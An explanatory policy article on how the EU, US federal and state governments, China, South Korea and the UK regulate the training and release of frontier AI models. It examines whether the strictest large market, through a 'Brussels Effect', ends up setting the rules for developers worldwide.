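# Conflicting national approvals for frontier AI, and whether the strictest regulator decides

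## Which governments can stop or delay a frontier model, and at what stage

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Each company trains a model once, at great cost, and then offers it in many countries. By December 2026 the European Union, China, South Korea and several American states had rules that apply to these models, and the US federal government had set up a voluntary review for developers. The authorities differ in what they ask for, when, and what they can do to a company that refuses.

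A developer that wants to sell one model everywhere has to deal with every government that regulates it, and observers disagree about whose demands decide what happens to the model. Some say the strictest large market sets the terms for everybody, while others say the developer's home government does. Some expect companies to drift towards the most lenient jurisdiction, and others hold that no government prevails until governments agree on a common procedure. "Strictest" here means the authority whose demands on a given model are the most burdensome to meet, whatever its country. All of these views rest on assumptions about what each government can lawfully stop, which is quite different for training a model than for releasing it.

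### The stages of a model's life

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, divides a model's life into development and deployment. Governments' legal powers vary within those two phases, so this section separates five stages.

During planning, the developer chooses the model's architecture, gathers data and reserves chips and data-centre time. The training run is the computation that produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Pre-training on a broad dataset comes first and has traditionally taken most of the computation. The developer then refines the model, for example by fine-tuning it on narrower data or training it further on people's ratings of its answers.

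Internal use begins as soon as the weights exist. Staff test the model and use it in their own work, sometimes long before any customer sees it. Release can then be sudden or gradual. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, gave its Mythos model to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before wider release. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download ("open weights"), after which it is impossible in practice to recall them.

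Updates after release raise the legal question of when an altered model becomes a new one. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a model already within the bill's scope would have counted as a separate model once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

### Where a government's power comes from

Territory is the oldest source of a government's power to stop or delay a model. A government has authority over the companies, people and buildings within its borders, so it can issue orders, question staff, seize servers and prosecute. This power applies at every stage, including training and internal use. It belongs above all to the home government, meaning the one with legal authority over the developer's company, staff and weights. If the developer rents a data centre abroad, the host country has some of the same power over the computation,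 but not over the company.

A government has power over foreign developers because it can set conditions on selling models to its residents. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, whether or not it has an establishment there. European regulators can fine a provider that breaks the rules or bar it from the market, but they cannot send officers to switch off a computer in Texas.

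Governments can also stop or delay a frontier model by restricting access to chips and cloud computing. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, and a few countries control their design and manufacture. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such restrictions affect a model at the planning stage. They are imprecise because officials decide about a buyer or a destination, usually without seeing any assessment of the model the buyer plans to train.

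### Consent, notice and withdrawal

An approval rule requires a developer to wait for a government decision before releasing a model, while a notification rule lets it lawfully proceed once it has informed the authority, which has no veto. This is the difference that matters most to a developer, but commentators often obscure it by calling all pre-release rules "approval".

De facto approval, which falls between the two, is a government review that developers wait for although no law requires them to. Whether it exists depends on how developers behave, so reading the law is not enough to establish it. A company may wait because it fears the government will use some other power against it, or because its competitors wait.

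A government may also allow a model's release but keep the power to withdraw it. This works fairly well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can cut off access. It works badly for open-weight models, where a power that begins at release may come too late. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that measures to ensure compliance may be more difficult to implement after an open-source release.

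### Why the rules count computation

Lawmakers need a way to pick out frontier models before anyone has tested them, and most have chosen the amount of computation in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. For an ordinary dense language model, engineers estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That lies just above the European threshold of 10^25 and at about an eighth of the 10^26 that California and South Korea use. The developer chooses N and D before the run starts, so it can work out in advance which rules it will trigger.

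*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute thresholds partly because regulators can estimate compute before training and verify it afterwards, and because a high threshold spares universities and small companies. It also acknowledges that particular capabilities can jump unexpectedly, even though a model's error rate falls fairly smoothly as compute increases. Another weakness is that counting methods differ. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

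Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. Research cited in the article estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a run of 10^25 FLOP would match an older run of 10^26 after about two and a half years, so increasingly capable models would fall below an unchanged threshold. The article therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the threshold. The European Union uses compute in roughly this way.

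### The European Union: notice during training, powers over the market

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its strictest requirements for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in this category if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

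Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. The duty can therefore arise during training or even before it. According to Recital 112, developers can know that a model will meet the threshold before training is complete because they allocate computing resources in advance. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. Article 52 contains no waiting period, so training can continue while officials review the submission.

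This early notice is in some tension with the Act's scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells providers that they must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The two positions are consistent if the duty falls only on developers that intend to sell in Europe. A company that trained a model purely for its own use elsewhere, and never offered it or a product built on it in the Union, would then have no obligation to the Commission.

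Before release, the provider must evaluate the model and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. According to *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, either the provider or outside testers can carry out the evaluation, but they must do so before the model is first placed on the market. No official has to approve the result before launch.

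According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the Code as voluntary and accepted by the Commission as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance; providers that don't sign must satisfy the Act by other means. In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to report a model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. They also promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. This second promise is the closest European practice comes to a condition on training.

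Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission can now demand information under Article 91. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging of what the evaluators do.

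*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request mitigation if an evaluation raises serious concern. It also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

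Any power the Commission has to stop a model before it goes on sale comes largely from Article 5(3) of the July regulation. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the article allows the Commission to order interim measures that include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. This requirement limits the power, but perhaps not by much, because the Act obliges providers to mitigate systemic risks and weak safeguards could themselves be an infringement.

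The Commission's power to order restrictions looks less legally secure than its wording suggests. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission "request" restrictions, while the power to "order" them in urgent cases appears in an implementing regulation about procedure. A developer with a lot at stake could plausibly challenge that power in court. Fining a provider normally takes longer, because the provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. The Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says it reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue fails.

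### The United States: a voluntary review and powers outside it

Congress has passed no statute on the release of frontier models. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order concerns cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

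The order's 30-day period ends when the developer first gives the model to trusted outsiders, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The developer may then keep the model within that group for as long as it likes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft had a 90-day window, officials had briefed developers on the order, and one unsigned draft would have made it mandatory.

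Under section 3(c) of the order's final text, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The disclaimer covers training as well as release, but it applies only to its own section, and section 5 preserves federal agencies' existing legal authority. That limit matters because in June 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts that episode with the order as a different approach by the same government.

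Lawyers at Ropes & Gray argue that the voluntary review could become de facto approval. They say that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become the standard by which others judge a company, and that firms outside the scheme may face informal pressure. They add that a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, because the criteria are secret. A cautious company would therefore have reason to ask before every major release. A foreign developer could face trouble at home for submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

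These predictions are reasonable, but there is little public evidence of how developers behave under the scheme. In early August, an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

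Shortly before the framework was completed, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed among the open questions the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was "truly voluntary". Secrecy has made these questions hard for outsiders to answer. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, or that the criteria might be too narrow to cover the models that matter, which is the opposite of the failure Ropes & Gray describe.

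A second voluntary instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during both training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. The accord is not a law, creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

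The White House announced deadlines later, after a meeting on 3 December. The companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. The accord is the only federal arrangement that deals directly with training runs, but it gives officials no power to interrupt one.

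### California and the states that followed it

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also notify the state of critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

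*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind California's law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. The study presents this approach as a response to the dilemma that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society exposed. As a result, California does not require approval before release, and a developer that publishes a candid report about a worrying model has met the reporting duty and may launch it.

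The study finds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with billions in revenue, these penalties are small compared with the European maximum. The state laws work mainly through publicity and the risk that a prosecutor or plaintiff might later use a company's published promises against it.

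### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China has the strictest control at release. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, applies to public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes any general chatbot. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This filing works as an approval, because in practice providers cannot launch a model publicly until officials have examined it and accepted the filing.

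The Chinese test also differs in content from the European and American rules. A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set that it should not answer. Political content comes first in the standard's list of risks, whereas the European and American rules concentrate on harms such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Article 2 of the Measures exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the procedure does not cover training, internal use or foreign developers that stay out of the Chinese market.

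South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, along with conditions on how advanced and consequential the system is. Operators of systems that meet these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry, which can order them to stop or correct a violation. For a large developer, such an order would matter more than the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

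The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests some models before release by agreement with their developers, but a developer could decline without breaking any law on frontier AI.

The position in December 2026 is then as follows.

| Authority | Trigger | Stage | Power | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notice from training onwards; other powers mainly at and after EU release | Information, evaluation, restriction, recall; urgent interim orders | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
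| US federal government, Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Before release to trusted partners | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | None |
| US federal government, September accord | Company's signature | Training and deployment | None; companies run controls and hire auditors | None |
| California | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500m revenue | Internal use, release, incidents | Disclosure and reporting | $1m per violation |
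| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Release, incidents | Disclosure and reporting | $1m, then $3m |
| China | Public service able to shape opinion | Before public launch | Assessment and filing, in practice an approval; suspension | Set by cybersecurity and data laws |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP and further conditions | Whole life of the system | Risk reports; orders to stop or correct | 30m won |
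| United Kingdom | None | Before release, by agreement | None specific to frontier models | None |

### Whether any government must consent to a training run

None of these authorities requires developers to get consent before they start training. The European Union comes closest, because developers may have to notify it before a training run ends, but it requires only notice at that point. The American order explicitly says that it does not require a licence for development. China's procedure begins when a model is offered to the public, South Korea requires risk management but not prior permission, and California requires documents. A government can still prevent a run indirectly by refusing an export licence for chips, and a home government may have general powers to halt one, but neither is a procedure for approving or rejecting a proposed model.

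Some proposals would require government approval before a frontier model is trained. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a national regulator to license training above a compute threshold. Developers could not begin training until the regulator approved their application. Large data centres would also need licences, so that companies could not avoid applying by renting capacity. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, suggests a more incremental path in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI...* (2025). His next steps for national law include risk assessments and approvals before large training runs, reports on the use of data centres, and a separate approval at release. The bills listed by the Congressional Research Service are more modest. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models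 to be evaluated before deployment but would not restrict training.

The case for acting before training ends is that once the weights exist, someone can steal them, the developer can use the model internally, and publishing the weights cannot be undone. If one country refuses release, the same weights also remain available to every other country, since a single training run serves them all.

The main difficulty with deciding before training is that there is no model to test, so the official would have to rely on planned compute, the behaviour of earlier models and the developer's promises. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives reason to doubt that this is enough, because capabilities sometimes emerge without warning at larger scale and compute is an imprecise guide to harm. A regulator would probably refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. Belfield's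 second gate at release would partly address this by letting officials correct the first decision once they have results, but it cannot undo the risks of theft and internal use between the two gates.

A training licence also needs a government that can enforce it. The best placed are the developer's home government, the country that hosts the data centre and the countries that control the chips. A country with a large market could in principle influence training too, by refusing to allow the release of any model trained without prior consent. Since the developer must choose its data and computing budget before it knows how the model will turn out, such a rule would affect the single training run that serves all markets. No government has yet made prior consent to training a condition of sale.

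## The view that the strictest large market sets the rules for everyone

Many scholars think a large market with strict rules already shapes what companies make for everyone, even if it has no say over training. They argue that this requires neither a treaty nor any power over foreign companies. A firm that wants to sell in the strict market changes its product to qualify, then sells that version everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. If this holds for frontier AI, the European Union has considerable influence over models that American companies train in American data centres.

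### From car exhausts to the Brussels Effect

The idea began with car emission limits. When Congress was passing the Clean Air Act in the 1970s, smog in Los Angeles was so bad that California wanted an exemption to set stricter limits than the federal ones. Other states later tightened their limits to match. David Vogel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, named this pattern the "California effect". He told Ma and Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, that the same pattern appears with the state's rules on appliances, building codes and hazardous materials.

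Researchers disagree about how general the pattern is. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined the overall cost of reducing pollution in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. Both results could be right if strict rules spread through traded goods, which one factory makes for many markets, but hardly at all through rules on local plants. Frontier models are more like these traded goods than like local plants.

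Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea from American states to the world. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU can entrench its rules in foreign markets without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules abroad even though no law there requires it, and de jure when other governments enact similar rules.

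Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for the de facto effect: a large market, a regulator with the capacity to enforce, the will to make strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that a company cannot cheaply divide between markets. When all five hold, she says, "the more stringent regulator prevails", even when great powers disagree. She argues that Vogel's theory explains the role of market size and economies of scale but neglects the regulator's capacity and a company's other reasons for selling a single product.

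### The five conditions, applied to frontier models

The European market is large, with 450 million consumers according to Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by the Brookings Institution. A market that size is especially attractive to a frontier developer because training a model costs the same however many countries it serves, so each new market brings in revenue for little more than the cost of running the model. But a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere can survive without Europe, which limits the market's appeal.

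In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, the legal scholars Almada and Radu (2024) rate the EU's regulatory capacity favorably. They point to the expert group that preceded the AI Act, the AI specialists hired by European and national bodies, and decades of experience with product safety. But the European Commission's enforcement powers over frontier models are only a few months old, and developers have had little time to learn how strictly it will use them.

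Strictness is harder to judge. In February 2024, Almada and Radu counted the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk among the few areas where the AI Act was stricter than practice elsewhere. China is stricter in requiring approval before launch and compulsory refusals. By Bradford's logic, those refusals might also have spread. But in discussing online speech, she explains that technology companies don't adopt China's stricter rules because they want customers to associate them with values the customers accept. She adds that China would need to open its market properly to foreign companies before it could have an effect like Europe's. A strict rule therefore spreads only if foreign companies can enter the market that sets it and customers elsewhere accept its demands.

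Bradford's condition that the targets of regulation cannot move away refers to consumers, as opposed to capital, which can go wherever rules are lighter. The AI Act applies to providers that sell in Europe wherever they are based, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters or a data centre while it still sells there. According to Almada and Radu, providers also have little room to argue their way out of the systemic-risk category. A rule based on where a model is trained would not meet Bradford's condition, because a data centre is capital and a developer can build the next one abroad.

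Bradford thinks the last condition, indivisibility, matters most in her theory. Sometimes the cause is legal, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In other cases the technology is hard to separate, a second version costs too much, or the company wants one brand with one reputation. Gmeiner (2026) notes in a master's thesis, *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, that a company can usually build separate versions for Europe and America, but maintaining a single version costs considerably less.

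Almada and Radu expect general-purpose models to be hard to divide by market. Few companies can afford the data and computation, and smaller firms build their products on those companies' models, so neither group can easily produce a separate European version. That seems right for the weights, which come from a single training run. It is less clear for a developer's other choices, such as filters, features and launch dates, which can differ by country within technical limits. The strictest market may therefore prevail on some rules but not others, even for the same model.

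### The choice between complying everywhere, splitting and leaving

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) restates Bradford's conditions as two commercial decisions for a company facing a strict new rule. The company decides whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product worldwide or keep a non-compliant version for other countries. In practice, companies weigh the two decisions together.

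A company that stays in the strict market pays the fixed cost of compliance whichever version it sells abroad, so that cost does not affect the second decision, whether to sell the strict version everywhere. For that decision, the company weighs the customers it may lose because they prefer the looser version, and any added cost per sale, against the cost of maintaining and documenting two products.

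To illustrate the decision with invented figures, suppose a developer earns 20 in the strict market and 80 elsewhere. Compliance costs 2, a separate version costs 5, and applying the strict rule everywhere reduces revenue outside the strict market by 3.

- Complying everywhere yields 20 + 80 − 2 − 3 = 95.
- Splitting yields 20 + 80 − 2 − 5 = 93.
- Leaving the strict market yields 80.

The developer complies everywhere, so even customers in places without the rule get the strict product. Now suppose the rule causes a loss of 25 abroad instead of 3.

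| Choice | Rule loses 3 elsewhere | Rule loses 25 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 95 | 73 |
| Split | 93 | 93 |
| Leave the strict market | 80 | 80 |

With the higher loss, the developer sells a separate version in the strict market, and the strict regulator's rules apply only there. If the developer cannot sell separate versions, it does better by leaving the strict market (80) than by complying everywhere (73). The strict market then loses the product, and its regulator has no influence over the version sold elsewhere.

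With the same figures, a developer that can make a separate version complies everywhere only if the loss is below 5, the cost of splitting. If a separate version is impossible, the developer complies everywhere as long as the loss is below 18, the value of the strict market after compliance costs. The strict regulator therefore has much more influence over other markets when the product can't be split, but it loses the product altogether if it asks too much. The size of the strict market also matters. If that market brought in only 4, complying everywhere would yield 79 even with the small loss of 3, and the developer would leave the strict market.

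For a frontier model, the developer's loss from applying a strict rule everywhere depends on what the rule requires. Safety tests, a published risk framework or an incident report hardly change what customers in other countries receive. A rule that makes the model refuse useful requests could lose the developer a good deal of business, as could a delay of several weeks while competitors sell. But a delay is easy to limit to one market, because the developer can launch the same weights elsewhere first. The theory therefore predicts that strict rules on testing and documentation will spread, while strict rules on whether and when a model may launch will more often stay local.

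Siegmann and Anderljung make the simplifying assumption that a product that satisfies the EU is lawful everywhere else. They acknowledge that incompatible rules in another country would undermine the Brussels effect. A developer facing such rules could not comply everywhere.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, and what happened

The two researchers published their forecasts in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The Commission's draft of the AI Act then had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which the researchers called foundation models. They were most confident of a de facto effect for products such as medical devices and for some systems for managing workers. They thought the effect was likely in some cases for foundation models, depending on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final Act covered these models, and whether compliance required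 "early forking", in which the European and non-European versions diverge as early as pre-training.

The Act did come to cover the models. Early forking has mattered less, because the safety duties consist mainly of testing, reducing risks, securing the weights and reporting, none of which requires a separately trained European model. This weakens one reason for expecting a worldwide effect, but there is now another: a developer that tests a set of weights to comply with the Act has also tested the weights it sells in Brazil, and it would gain nothing by discarding the results.

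They also judged that the United States was unlikely to legislate more strictly than the EU, and so far Congress has not. But the forecast covered only legislation, and the most forceful American action, the suspension imposed on Anthropic in June 2026, came from the executive branch. They expected China to adopt stricter rules than Europe's in some fields, but thought these would spread little beyond its borders, partly because companies often make products specially for the Chinese market. China's chatbot rules have so far matched that forecast.

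They also predicted that companies under strict rules would lobby for similar rules elsewhere, so that competitors would carry the same burden. In December 2025, Anthropic called for a federal law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and test results. Its proposal resembles California's disclosure law more than the AI Act, and it includes no power like the Commission's to restrict or recall a model.

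The Brussels Effect was incomplete even in its most famous case, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018. The law had already changed practice in Europe, but Siegmann and Anderljung cite research which found that only 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. If some frontier AI developers similarly extended some duties worldwide, that would count as a success for the theory but fall well short of one regulator deciding for everyone.

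### One safety framework for several governments

By 22 July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral had said they would sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Microsoft seemed likely to sign, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*.

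Most of the relevant providers have now signed the *Code of Practice* (2025), which shows that they want to stay in the European market, the first step in Siegmann and Anderljung's account. The signatures are weak evidence for the second step, because a company can sign the Code and still behave differently outside Europe. They also don't show whether a signatory complies within Europe, since under the Code adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anderljung served as a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the Code.

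The frameworks that developers publish are better evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is both the framework that California's law requires and the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Code. The public text is therefore the same for both regimes, although the full European framework is a separate document. The public text even uses the same term, "systemic risk", for California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic ones.

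The document sets OpenAI's duties by model and does not distinguish between countries. It covers every frontier model under California's definition and every model with systemic risk under the European one. The European threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would be covered only because of European law, but OpenAI would have one risk assessment of it for all its markets. If the remaining risks are unacceptable, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards, and it does not limit this promise to Europe or California. However, it does not promise the same features, safeguards or launch date everywhere, and it adapts its safeguards to how it distributes each model.

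Other developers have taken similar routes. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and for "other regulatory requirements". A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents as attempts to satisfy both California and the EU, and notes that Google DeepMind has no separate compliance document. Google relies on one company-wide policy, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

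METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has also published *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that any developer can copy. It draws mainly on the European Code and secondarily on companies' existing policies. One would expect this if the Code is the most demanding text and a developer who meets it already meets most of the requirements of other regimes.

It is much less certain that Brussels caused the convergence. Companies began publishing voluntary frameworks in September 2023, almost two years before the Code was final, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, which refused to sign the Code. When Anthropic announced it would sign, it said the Code advanced principles the company had long supported.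 According to PPC Land, the Code's frameworks build on policies companies already had. The developers evidently had some influence on the regulator.

A defender of the theory could answer that developers wrote their early policies with regulation in view, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Anthropic's reason for supporting California's law offers a stronger answer. It argued that a legal duty stops companies from quietly abandoning such commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies. On this account, the strict regulator makes an existing practice harder to drop. But Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary policies separate from their compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and its legal document applies the relevant parts of that framework. A developer with separate documents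 can cut the legal one back to the minimum if the law weakens.

Surveys of companies' statements add little evidence for this view. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But a company may mention a law because it sells in Europe, without applying it anywhere else. The article also acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier European rules by changing only their services for Europe.

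### Engler's objection: companies can vary software by country

Engler, writing about the draft Act, expected it to have global impact but only a limited Brussels Effect. He thought the effect would be clear for AI in manufactured products, because varying a production line is expensive, and strong for large online platforms. LinkedIn, for instance, trains its systems on data from a user network that isn't divided by country, so changes made for Europe would affect the whole platform. But a company that builds separate hiring tools for separate employers would probably follow the Act only for its European customers, since software is easier to vary than a production line.

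Engler did not consider frontier models, and the best reply to his objection uses his own reasoning. A frontier model is more like LinkedIn than the custom hiring tool, because one set of weights serves users everywhere. The objection still applies to the products that developers build on top of the model. Engler notes that companies already offer different phone apps in different countries because of language and law, and he expects them to add a notice that a chatbot is a machine only where the law requires it. Developers could also limit some safeguards to the countries that require them.

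He also argued that the EU would not write the rules alone, since foreign companies, standards bodies and other governments would all influence them. The Code's history supports this. Developers supplied much of the model for the Code, so they lose little by following it everywhere, which helps explain why they accept it so readily. In terms of the worked example, their loss is nearer 3 than 25. The Code's success so far is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the EU demanded something that developers strongly opposed.

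Mok, a more recent sceptic, argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect was stronger for online shopping and social media than it is for AI. Governments now want models trained on their own languages, national AI companies and control over their own data, while the United States and China put competition first. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* replies that the lack of alternative global standards still favours Europe, and that if Europe's influence fades, over-confident law-makers will be to blame. For frontier models, the trend Mok describes is a slower threat to the effect than it sounds, because few countries can afford to train one.

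### Almada and Radu's objection: the wrong protection may spread

Almada and Radu accept that the AI Act will probably have a Brussels Effect for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but they worry that it will spread product-safety methods that are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the internal market and borrowed the methods of product safety. These methods treat risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, but some rights violations are hard to quantify, and others build up from many small acts that don't look serious alone.

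If companies adopt this approach worldwide, they and the public may assume that a compliant system also respects people's rights. Developers would then give less attention to what the technical requirements leave out. Governments with few experts might copy the law along with its gaps. Almada and Radu add that the EU has been pressing to make a separate Council of Europe treaty on AI resemble the Act, even though the treaty is based on human rights and could have filled some of those gaps.

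The best reply is that the frontier rules deal mostly with harms that suit the product-safety method better, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The limits on the EU's powers also do not bind other countries, so they can pass laws on rights alongside any safety rules they copy, as Almada and Radu recognise.

The reply is weaker for manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI includes among its systemic risks. OpenAI has detailed capability tiers for cyberattacks and weapons, but it calls its method for assessing manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after launch may work better than testing before it. A risk to democratic life therefore gets the least developed treatment in a document written to satisfy the law, roughly as Almada and Radu predicted.

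### Whether other legislatures have copied the EU

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways European rules could enter foreign law. A government may use them as a blueprint, which the researchers thought plausible for smaller countries and for California. The EU may promote them in international bodies, and companies that already comply may lobby for them. Trade conditions may also reward governments that adopt them, though the researchers thought this implausible for AI.

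There is no clear case of a legislature copying the EU's frontier rules. South Korea's compute threshold and risk-management duties resemble the EU's, but its threshold is higher and its fines are far smaller. California's law and the European Code both include safety frameworks and incident reports, but California's law gives regulators no power to have a model withdrawn. That power is the part of the European system that matters most to a developer planning a launch.

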